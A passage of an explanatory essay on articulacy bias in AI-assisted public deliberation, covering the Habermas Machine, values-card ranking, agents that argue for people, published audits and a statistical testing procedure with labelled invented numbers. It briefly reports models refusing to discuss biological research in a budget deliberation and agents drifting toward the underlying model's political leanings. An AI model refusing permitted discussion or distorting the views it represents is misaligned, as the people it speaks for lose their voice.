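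| People the model reads badly | Chance that draft A wins the simulated election |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 78% |
| The two who prefer B | 87% |
| The three who prefer A | 36% |

When the majority writes unclearly, its preferred draft usually loses, even though the model isn't biased towards either draft. These numbers are invented, and the real system has more candidates and shows people several of them. But a draft that loses badly enough in the simulation never reaches the real vote.

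One correction that Tessler and colleagues discuss is to have the software account for its uncertainty. It would record a 60 per cent chance that Derek prefers A, instead of guessing that he does. This avoids casting a confident wrong vote for him, but it also shrinks his vote. If *p* is the probability that someone prefers A, that person adds *p − (1 − p)* to A's expected lead. Derek adds 0.2, while Joan, with a recorded chance of 90 per cent, adds 0.8. Even with the calculation done correctly, he would have a quarter of her influence because he wrote less clearly.

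Getting more information from Derek is a better solution. The 2026 paper suggests showing people the software's predictions so that they can correct them. This would suit Derek, because he can reject a prediction like "You would probably prefer the first draft to the second" with one click. But it would use up some of the time the software saves.

Better training may help too. The model that predicted rankings in the Habermas Machine was small and rather old even in 2024, but it did better than a large general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on real people's rankings. They recruited most of those people through a crowdsourcing site, which probably has few users who dislike writing. Tessler and colleagues say that training data should cover different communication styles as well as different opinions.

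Researchers could look for this problem without recruiting new participants. The project has published its data, including people's opinions, and participants ranked the drafts themselves, so researchers could rerun the predictions and check whether they are less accurate for people who wrote short opinions. If they are, organisers would know whose votes the simulation gets wrong more often. This wouldn't prove that the wording was the cause, because people who write little may also have less settled preferences.

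### Summaries of summaries

A group statement is easy to check against five opinions, but not against a thousand. Tessler and colleagues say that in a large group, a machine optimised for endorsement might write short, bland statements, and that it would be hard to tell whether it had based any of them on opinions nobody expressed. Sharoff has a similar worry about a council that uses a model to summarise public comments.

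One proposal is to combine statements in stages. The organisers would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten resulting statements. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which makes the process easier to check than a single summary of all the residents' views.

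But a point can be lost at each stage. Suppose 300 of the residents hold a view and are scattered among the tables at random, and a point survives a stage only if at least three of the ten texts being combined contain it. If all 300 express the view clearly, it is almost certain to reach the final statement. If only half of them do, the chance falls to about 51 per cent, even though someone who read all thousand comments would see the point 150 times and almost certainly notice it.

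The Habermas Machine has no fixed rule of three in ten, so this example shows only how a moderate difference in clarity could grow from one stage to the next. A view can also be lost because it is rare rather than badly worded. Under the same rule, a view held by 50 of the 1,000 people would survive at about one table and almost certainly go no further, however well those 50 people wrote.

Residents could complain that their table's statement leaves out their point, but that again takes confidence and some skill with words. A more reliable safeguard would be to list every point raised at every table, with the number of people who raised it, and attach the list to the final statement. An official could then see that 50 people had asked for a ramp.

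### Ranking values cards

Klingefjord and colleagues keep people's values cards separate in their moral graph instead of blending them into one text, merging only cards that seem to express the same value. They rank the cards by asking participants which values are wiser. They call a value wiser, roughly, if it clarifies what mattered in another value or balances it with something else that matters.

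Few people could make this judgement from two cards alone, so GPT-4 looked for cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. It then wrote a story about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, or chose "not sure". When most people who judged a pair agreed, the software added a link from the first card to the second.

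To rank the cards, the designers used PageRank, the method Google originally used for web pages. In simplified form, the score of card *v* is

*s(v) = b + δ Σ s(u)/L(u)*

where the sum covers every card *u* that links to *v*, *L(u)* is the number of links leaving *u*, *b* is a small amount that every card gets, and *δ* is a number below 1, commonly 0.85. A card therefore gains more from beating a card that has itself beaten others. If B beats A and C beats B, then A scores *b*, B scores 1.85*b* and C scores about 2.57*b*. A fourth card, D, that the software never compared with anything also scores *b*, the same as the card at the bottom of the chain.

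Joan's prose gives her no direct advantage here, since a model writes everybody's card. A card with unusual content could still do badly. If Derek's card resembles nobody else's, the model may not pair it with another card or write a story about it, which would leave him in D's position. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, so an average card had only one or two links pointing to it, and missing one could matter a lot. If the software instead merges his card with a more common one, nobody can vote on what was distinctive about his.

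The stories are also a problem because the prompts were designed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the stories were well told. The designers acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the result and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. An organiser could test this by having the model write some stories in the opposite direction. If people agree that moving from A to B makes someone wiser, and a comparable group agrees that moving from B to A does too, the ranking of those two cards depends on the story.

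Some evidence favours the method. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the value that came up most often among women who had had or considered an abortion. As the software took in more participants' judgements, this value rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the designers simply counted votes. So this kind of ranking can lift a value held by a few people with relevant experience. But those women may have been as articulate as anyone else in the sample, so we can learn little from this one example about unusual wording.

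### Sending an agent to argue

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence on wording and influence. In the system it describes, an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. The researchers first tested the system on 368 personas, fictional people whose life stories and answers a language model had written.

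In 1,000 early trials, groups of five agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. The personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, but they also found it in another group's policy 69 per cent of the time. Only the difference, about 22 percentage points, can be attributed to having taken part. If an organiser asks "Does this summary include your view?" and gets mostly yeses, many of those people might have said yes to another group's summary too.

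Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task with real conflict, in which each group divided a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, these were asking people's consent, limiting government surveillance, using less personal data, and paying people for their data. After every round, another model, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget from what the agents had said, and its last draft was the result. If a persona wanted to give priority *i* a share of *pᵢ* per cent and the group gave it *gᵢ*, the similarity between the two budgets was

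*S = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|*

A persona who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would have a similarity of 80 with a group that gave each priority 25.

The main experiment covered 5,947 of these deliberations, after the researchers dropped 53 in which a model refused to discuss biological research. They randomly varied how long an agent's messages should be, how cooperative and how analytical it should be, whether it should state its persona's preferred percentages or exaggerate them, when it spoke, and which model it ran on. Every factor except analytical style had a significant effect. They then ran another 6,000 deliberations using only Google's Gemini models. The pattern was the same, and the effect sizes in that second run were as follows.

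| Change | Effect on similarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-point scale | +0.34 |
| Stating the persona's percentages, compared with giving no numbers | +2.45 |
| Arguing for exaggerated percentages, compared with giving no numbers | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later in each round | +0.44 |
| One step more analytical on a ten-point scale | −0.01 (not significant) |
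| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.28 |

These effects are small, but so was the effect of taking part at all. On average, personas' budgets had a similarity of 74.99 to their own group's result and 68.77 to other groups' results on the same topic, a difference of 6.22 points. Message length ranged from about 5 to 100 words, and the effect across that range was about 3.4 points. If the effect is linear, agents with the shortest messages gained their personas about 4.5 points and those with the longest about 7.9.

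The researchers assigned message length at random, so the wordy agents did not represent different views from the terse ones. This comes very close to the symbolic definition of articulacy bias, with word count standing in for articulacy. The terse agents had interviewed their personas in the same way and could draw on the same kinds of reasons but, like Derek, they had less room to mention them. This is a reply to the objection that longer messages deserve more influence because they contain more reasons.

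The result for analytical style is more surprising. Agents' styles ranged from simple appeals to emotion and identity in everyday words to stepwise arguments with evidence, and Sanders and Young would have expected the arguments to have more influence. In the Gemini run, going from one end of this range to the other was unlikely to have changed similarity by much more than half a point in either direction. Perhaps plain talk is less of a disadvantage with language models than with committees. However, all these agents wrote fluent English, so the experiment didn't include answers that were hard to follow.

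Cooperative agents lost influence, so people might also lose influence if a tool makes their messages more polite, as the assistant in Argyle's gun-control chats did. In a budget negotiation, such a tool might leave Derek with less of the budget.

Stating a number increased influence as much as adding nearly 70 words to each message, and anyone can state a number. Exaggerating the number gained no more influence than stating it honestly in the Gemini run, and less in the main experiment. An organiser could therefore ask every participant for figures and pass them all on, which would remove the advantage of those who think to mention them. The organiser could just as easily equalise the advantage of speaking late by rotating the order.

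The choice of model could produce a new inequality. In the main experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. If people bring their own agents to a consultation, those who can pay for a better one may have more influence, however articulate they are themselves. Organisers should give everybody the same model.

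### Personas who write too well

The researchers used simulation to run thousands of deliberations, but this left out the people whose articulacy is most in doubt. In a sample interview that Anthis and colleagues publish, a persona answers a question about biological research with a long paragraph. It answers a follow-up with another, calling for mandatory documentation and "a clear, unalterable chain of custody". The instructions allowed personas to answer in a few words, so some were probably much terser, but a language model still wrote their answers.

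The personas' preferred budgets also came from a model, which was given the interview when it chose them. So the experiment can show how far the result moved towards a stated preference, but not whether an interviewer would have understood a real person's preference. Anthis and colleagues say that they do not intend the personas as accurate forecasts of human behaviour, and that the personas are unlikely to match any real population.

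A language model wrote the final budgets too, so the effects may partly reflect how that model responds to different kinds of messages. The Policy Writer was the same version of Gemini in both runs. A human in that role might be bored by long messages or too easily persuaded by analytical ones. Repeating the experiment with several different Policy Writers, some of them human, would show which effects come from the discussion itself rather than from who reads it.

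The agents' own biases may also matter. Anthis and colleagues cite 2024 work by Taubenfeld and colleagues, who found that agents assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as a debate went on. Such drift would be worst for people with unusual views, because their agents would start furthest from those leanings.

### What 746 people thought of it

In a separate study, 746 Americans recruited through Prolific tried three ways of setting a budget. In the first, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Comparing the three on a ten-point scale, they rated the first 7.6 on average, the second 6.9 and the third 6.1.

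Anthis and colleagues report that having an agent represent people closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation. That figure fits the results of one questionnaire, but their direct comparison of the three processes implies about 58 per cent. Either way, most people preferred having an agent to talking to a single model, and liked speaking for themselves even more.

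People who find writing hard may feel differently. One participant had trouble keeping up with the AI agents in the direct discussion, and participants in general were enthusiastic about the idea of an agent that could argue better than they could. Race, gender and how much people enjoy hard thinking did not significantly predict which process they preferred, but none of these measures articulacy. The study also measured satisfaction and changes in opinion rather than influence on the budget.

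The agents in this study kept most of their messages to between 5 and 15 words, so nobody could gain much from long-winded messages. But the agents still varied in cooperativeness. People with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves, and one participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". If the system had let people adjust their agents, that participant could have told the agent to push harder, and the simulations suggest this would have worked. Derek might not know he could ask for this. About 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried that others would manipulate such a system.

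The organisers could fix every agent's settings, or give each one a limited number of turns, which Anthis and colleagues suggest but have not tested. They also point out that some people reasonably have more detailed and assertive views than others, and identical agents would hide that difference. It might be enough to ask everyone to rate how much the issue matters to them from one to seven, and have the agents pass on the rating. People could exaggerate their ratings, but they wouldn't need to be good with words to do so.

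## Testing a process for articulacy bias

An organiser can test a process for articulacy bias by running it on several hundred volunteers before opening it to the public. An outside reviewer could run the same test with the organiser's software. Either would need to find out how articulate the volunteers are and what they think without relying on the records the process produces, because the test is meant to check those records.

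### The procedure

1. Before people see the process, give them a short vocabulary test and ask about their schooling and first language. Ten words, each with five meanings to choose from, take a couple of minutes.
2. Ask a few closed questions about the topic. Keep the answers from the interviewer, from whoever writes the records and from whoever combines them.
3. Divide people into high and low articulacy by a rule chosen in advance. Within each group, randomly assign half to type their answers alone and half to get help from the model.
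4. Ask each person whether the finished record represents them.
5. Show each record, and nothing else, to a reader who predicts how that person answered one of the held-back questions.
6. Combine the records and measure how much each group influenced the result.
7. Work out the gap between the two articulacy groups in approval, fidelity and influence, first for typed answers and then for assisted ones, and see whether it changed.

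For the homework question, a held-back question might be whether the parent may still take the computer away after talking to the boy. Joan and Derek would both say yes. The tester should also include a checklist of reasons, because a record can show which side someone is on but omit their reasons.

The best held-back questions divide people about evenly. If 90 per cent of people say yes, a reader can be right 90 per cent of the time by always guessing yes, without reading anything. In the study Sharoff reports, the predictions of six models beat the simple rule that people always choose their favourite party's policies. A tester can set up a similar comparison by asking some readers to guess from a person's age and party alone.

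The timing of the closed questions also matters. If people answer them before the interview, the questions may put ideas into their heads, and if they answer afterwards, the interview may already have changed their minds. The tester can ask half of each group before and half after, and check whether the order affects the answers.

Influence is the hardest of the three to measure. Anthis and colleagues could compare each persona's budget with the budget of a group of five, but in a process with several hundred people, one person barely changes the result, and a model may write a different summary each time. The effect of removing 20 people at once is easier to measure. The tester removes 20 articulate people who share a view and measures how far the result moves away from that view, then puts them back and does the same with 20 less articulate people who hold it. Repeating this several times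 shows how much of the movement is chance.

### An invented example

Suppose that 800 people complete the test, 200 in each combination of articulacy and method. All the numbers here are invented.

| Measure | Method | High articulacy | Low articulacy | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves the record | Typed | 88% | 70% | 18 | 4.0 |
| Person approves the record | Assisted | 93% | 88% | 5 | 2.9 |
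| Reader predicts the answer | Typed | 80% | 72% | 8 | 4.3 |
| Reader predicts the answer | Assisted | 82% | 58% | 24 | 4.4 |

With help from the model, the approval gap falls by 13 points and the fidelity gap rises by 16. To see whether chance could explain these changes, the tester needs the standard error of each. For a percentage *p* from *n* people, the variance is *p(1 − p)/n*, and because four separate groups contribute to each change, their variances add up. For approval,

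*SE = √[(0.88 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 200] = √(0.4863 / 200) = 0.049*

and for fidelity,

*SE = √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 200] = √(0.7528 / 200) = 0.061*

Multiplying each standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin. The approval gap fell by 13 points, plus or minus 9.7, and the fidelity gap rose by 16, plus or minus 12.0. Neither range includes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either change. But the ranges are wide, and the true rise in the fidelity gap could be anywhere from 4 to 28 points.

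An organiser who had measured only approval would conclude that the model had removed most of the inequality. Derek's case shows how approval can rise while readers' guesses about a participant's views get worse. When he types "Ask what's up with him first", he may say that the record doesn't represent him, because he knows how much he left out. But the reader infers from "first" that something comes afterwards, and guesses correctly that he would let the parent take the computer away. If the model helps him, it might write, "Parents should listen to a child instead of punishing him." Derek approves this because he believes in listening and it sounds better than his own sentence, but the reader now guesses wrong. If Joan got the same sentence, she would tell the model to put the rules back in.

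Among less articulate people who had help, 176 approved their record, but the reader predicted only 116 answers correctly. At least 60 people therefore approved a record from which the reader drew the wrong conclusion. Among those who typed, 140 approved their record and the reader predicted 144 answers correctly, so there may have been no such cases.

### Testing the combining step

Even if every record is accurate, polished records may have more influence when the organisers combine them. A paired-wording test checks for this. The tester takes 100 views and writes each one in a plain version and a polished version, with the same reasons, conditions and firmness. A plain version might be "Buses stop too early. Nurses can't get home." The polished version would be "Evening services should run later, because nurses who finish late currently have no way of getting home." Somebody else should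 check that the polished versions add nothing new.

The tester has the model summarise 50 plain and 50 polished statements, then swaps the wording of every view and has the model summarise them again. Each run must mix the two styles because a summary has room for only so many points. If all the statements were plain, they would compete only with each other and might appear in the summary just as often as polished ones. People who don't know which wording the model saw then check whether each view is in the summary. Suppose they find the following, again with invented numbers.

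| | Survives when plain | Lost when plain |
|---|---|---|
| Survives when polished | 42 | 22 |
| Lost when polished | 7 | 29 |

Polished wording gets 64 views into the summary and plain wording 49. McNemar's test shows whether a difference like this could be chance. It ignores the 71 views that fared the same either way, since they reveal nothing about wording, and looks at the 29 that didn't. If wording made no difference, those 29 should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. With *b* views surviving only when polished and *c* only when plain,

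*χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 7)² / (22 + 7) = 225 / 29 = 7.76*

which gives a p-value of about 0.005. A difference this large would therefore turn up about once in 200 tests if wording had no effect. (Working out the coin tosses exactly gives about 0.008.) The test assumes that each view's fate is independent of the others', which isn't quite true when they compete for space, so it is worth repeating the exercise with the views divided into several smaller batches.

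The order of the statements can matter too. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that when models summarised European Parliament debates in one go, they under-represented those who spoke in the middle. The tester should therefore shuffle the statements in every run.

Some views will survive in one version and not in the other because the model is inconsistent. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured this inconsistency using complaints about American financial companies. Two models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, schooling and social class, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided what the complainant should get. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, complaints in a college-educated style won money 0.47 percentage points more often than those in a high-school style. But two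 versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8 per cent of the time, and 6.3 per cent of the time with GPT-5-mini.

So a system can treat social groups almost equally on average while each person's result still depends partly on chance. A tester can measure this effect by writing a second plain version of every view. If the two plain versions get different results nearly as often as a plain and a polished version do, most of the 29 differences come from the model's sensitivity to any change in wording. The imbalance between 22 and 7 would still suggest that polished versions have an advantage.

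### What published audits have measured

Researchers have used several parts of this procedure, but none of the audits below combines a separate measure of articulacy, held-back views and a measure of influence.

Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, came closest to comparing typed and assisted answers. Participants wrote mock comments on a proposed policy, some with a language model and some without, and reviewers rated the comments. The model's help made writing easier and raised ratings about equally at every level of education, so the gap in rated quality stayed about the same. Arsenault and Kreps suggest that the improvement may still matter more to less educated people, because it could lift their comments over the threshold at which officials take them seriously. That is plausible if such a threshold exists. But participants didn't report understanding the policy any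 better, and a high rating doesn't show that a comment reflects its writer's views.

*All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a commenter's name and occupation affect how models summarise their comment. The researchers took 182 public comments on two American environmental rules, added different names and occupations to them, and had eight models summarise every version, which produced over 106,000 summaries. Summaries of comments attributed to a street vendor kept slightly less of the meaning than summaries of the same comments attributed to a financial analyst, by about 1 per cent on the study's measure, and their reading level was 0.7 school grades lower. Names that suggested a race or gender made no consistent difference.

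Since the comment was identical each time, this is evidence of discounting, not articulacy bias. It still matters to an organiser, who may delete the names from a web form but leave in phrases that reveal the writer's occupation, such as "as a street vendor".

Kim and colleagues also found that comments with stronger arguments, clearer structure and richer vocabulary got more faithful summaries. But the stronger and weaker comments came from different people making different points, so the wording may not have been the cause. To test one aspect of the wording separately, the researchers added spelling and grammar mistakes to the weaker comments, and the summaries hardly changed. This is reassuring, but they added only 2 to 2.5 mistakes per 100 words, about half the rate they cite for native English speakers.

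*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audits the Canadian government's summary of public responses to a consultation on its AI strategy. The government had used language models to process the responses, and people reviewed the work. Mahajan took 5,253 responses on two topics, education and trust, and scored how close each one was in meaning to the nearest sentence of the official summary, which had six sentences per topic. The average score was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust, where 1 is a perfect match.

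The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than the rest after statistical adjustment, and assertive ones scored about 0.02 higher. Both effects appeared on both topics. This pattern is consistent with the summaries favouring people like Joan, but Mahajan had no separate record of what people thought and no data on their education. Short responses may also score low because they contain less for a sentence to match.

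Mahajan counted participants as effectively excluded by the summaries if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. His headline figures of 16.9 and 15.3 per cent are less alarming than they sound, because about 16 per cent of people fall below that line in any bell-shaped distribution. It is more informative to look at who was excluded. On trust, 88 per cent of a group of responses that distrusted technology and its oversight fell below the line, while none of a group about building public trust did. Differences that large suggest that exclusion depended more on the content of a response than on how it was expressed.

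Of the 2,392 people who responded on both topics, 154 fell below the line twice, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as a sign that exclusion partly depends on how a person writes. It could also reflect people's views, since someone who distrusts AI in schools probably also distrusts the people who regulate it. Held-back questions would have helped distinguish these explanations.

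Some governments have also evaluated their own tools. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, tested a system that sorts written responses into themes, including whether it was less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics. In British law these include age, sex, race and disability, but not education, so a tool could pass this check and still misfile Derek's response. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* describes another British tool, which the Scottish Government used in a consultation on cosmetic procedures. The tool's themes agreed well with those of human reviewers, scoring 0.76 out of 1 overall, but a single score can't show whether the errors fell mostly on people who write badly.

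Influence on an actual decision is even harder to audit. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) examines whether the US Environmental Protection Agency's responses to public comments depend on the commenters' resources. But commenters with more resources may have lawyers and scientists as well as better prose, so even a clear link between resources and responses would not establish articulacy bias.

### What can mislead

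Education is easy to ask about but is a poor measure of articulacy, since some people who left school at 15 write beautifully. A vocabulary test is a better measure, but an eloquent Somali speaker who knows little English will score badly on one in English. Putting people in the wrong group usually makes a process look fairer than it is. If a fifth of each group belongs in the other, a true gap of 24 points will be measured as about 14.

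The closed questions have biases of their own. People may misread them, agree out of politeness, or find that no option fits. If this happens more often to less articulate people, readers will predict their answers badly even from perfect records. The tester can ask the same question again a week later, and if people often contradict themselves, no reader could have predicted their answers much better. Random assignment helps because the typed and assisted groups answer the same flawed questions, so the change in the gap between more and less articulate people is more trustworthy than the size of that gap.

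Leaving people out of the data can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that 250 less articulate people started the typed version and only 200 finished. The reader's 144 correct predictions are 72 per cent of those who finished but 58 per cent of those who started. If everyone who started the assisted version finished it, typing would no longer have an advantage for this group. The tester should therefore report results for everyone who started, although these would still leave out people who never volunteered. In the published audits, Kim and colleagues also excluded comments of fewer than 50 words, and Mahajan removed very short responses and those in French.

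Small subgroups have wide margins of error, which shrink slowly as numbers grow. With 20 people in each cell instead of 200, the margin on the change in the fidelity gap would be 38 points instead of 12, and the result would be useless. An organiser who is worried about Somali speakers has to recruit more of them for the test rather than rely on the few who happened to take part. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. Out of 20 independent comparisons with no real difference, about one will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Priest guarded against this by registering his main hypotheses in advance and testing them once on complaints he had set aside.

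A language model used for reading and checking can be excellent at spotting blatant errors but unreliable on subtle ones, which are the kind a fluent rewrite is likely to contain. Priest had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, check whether the rewritten complaints had changed any fact that mattered. Both caught at least 98 per cent of the changes he had planted. On the ordinary rewrites, however, one flagged 3.3 per cent and the other 11.7 per cent, and they agreed on which ones to flag only slightly more often than chance.

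In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions and trained a small model to judge how well a summary represented an individual. They did so because general-purpose models, they report, agree only weakly with human judges. A model that grades records may also interpret model-written ones more easily, which would make the assisted group's results look better than they are. Human readers should do at least a few hundred of the predictions so the tester can check whether the model makes the same mistakes in both groups.

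### Choosing what to change

| Result | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Help narrows the gaps in approval and fidelity, and nobody's records get worse | Offer it to everyone |
| Help narrows the approval gap but widens the fidelity gap | Don't let the model's text stand alone. Keep people's own words beside it, check it against a particular case, and test again |
| Help narrows the fidelity gap only by making articulate people's records worse | Reject it or improve the interviewer |
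| Help changes neither gap | Save the money, or spend it on people who can help in person |
| Less articulate people drop out more when they get help | Shorten the interview, or offer speech or a human interviewer |
| Records are equally faithful, but polished ones survive more often | Leave the interview alone and change how the records are combined |

The invented example matches two of these rows, since help widened the fidelity gap and polished views were kept in the summary more often. Its organiser has to fix both the recording and the summarising. Polished views would still be kept more often if the records were better, and making only the summary fairer would give the inaccurate records more weight.

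For the combining step, the organiser could publish a list of every point with the number of people who made it, or first have a model rewrite all the statements in one plain style. Priest rewrote 500 of his complaints this way. This cut the education gap in how generous GPT-4o-mini's remedies were by 94 per cent and the class gap by 87 per cent, and the model still responded to the facts as strongly as before. But another of his systems, which had slightly favoured older and college-educated styles, slightly favoured younger and non-college-educated ones after the same rewriting. The rewriting also didn't clearly make decisions about individual complaints more consistent. An organiser who adds a rewriting step should therefore repeat the paired-wording test with the model that will produce the real summary.
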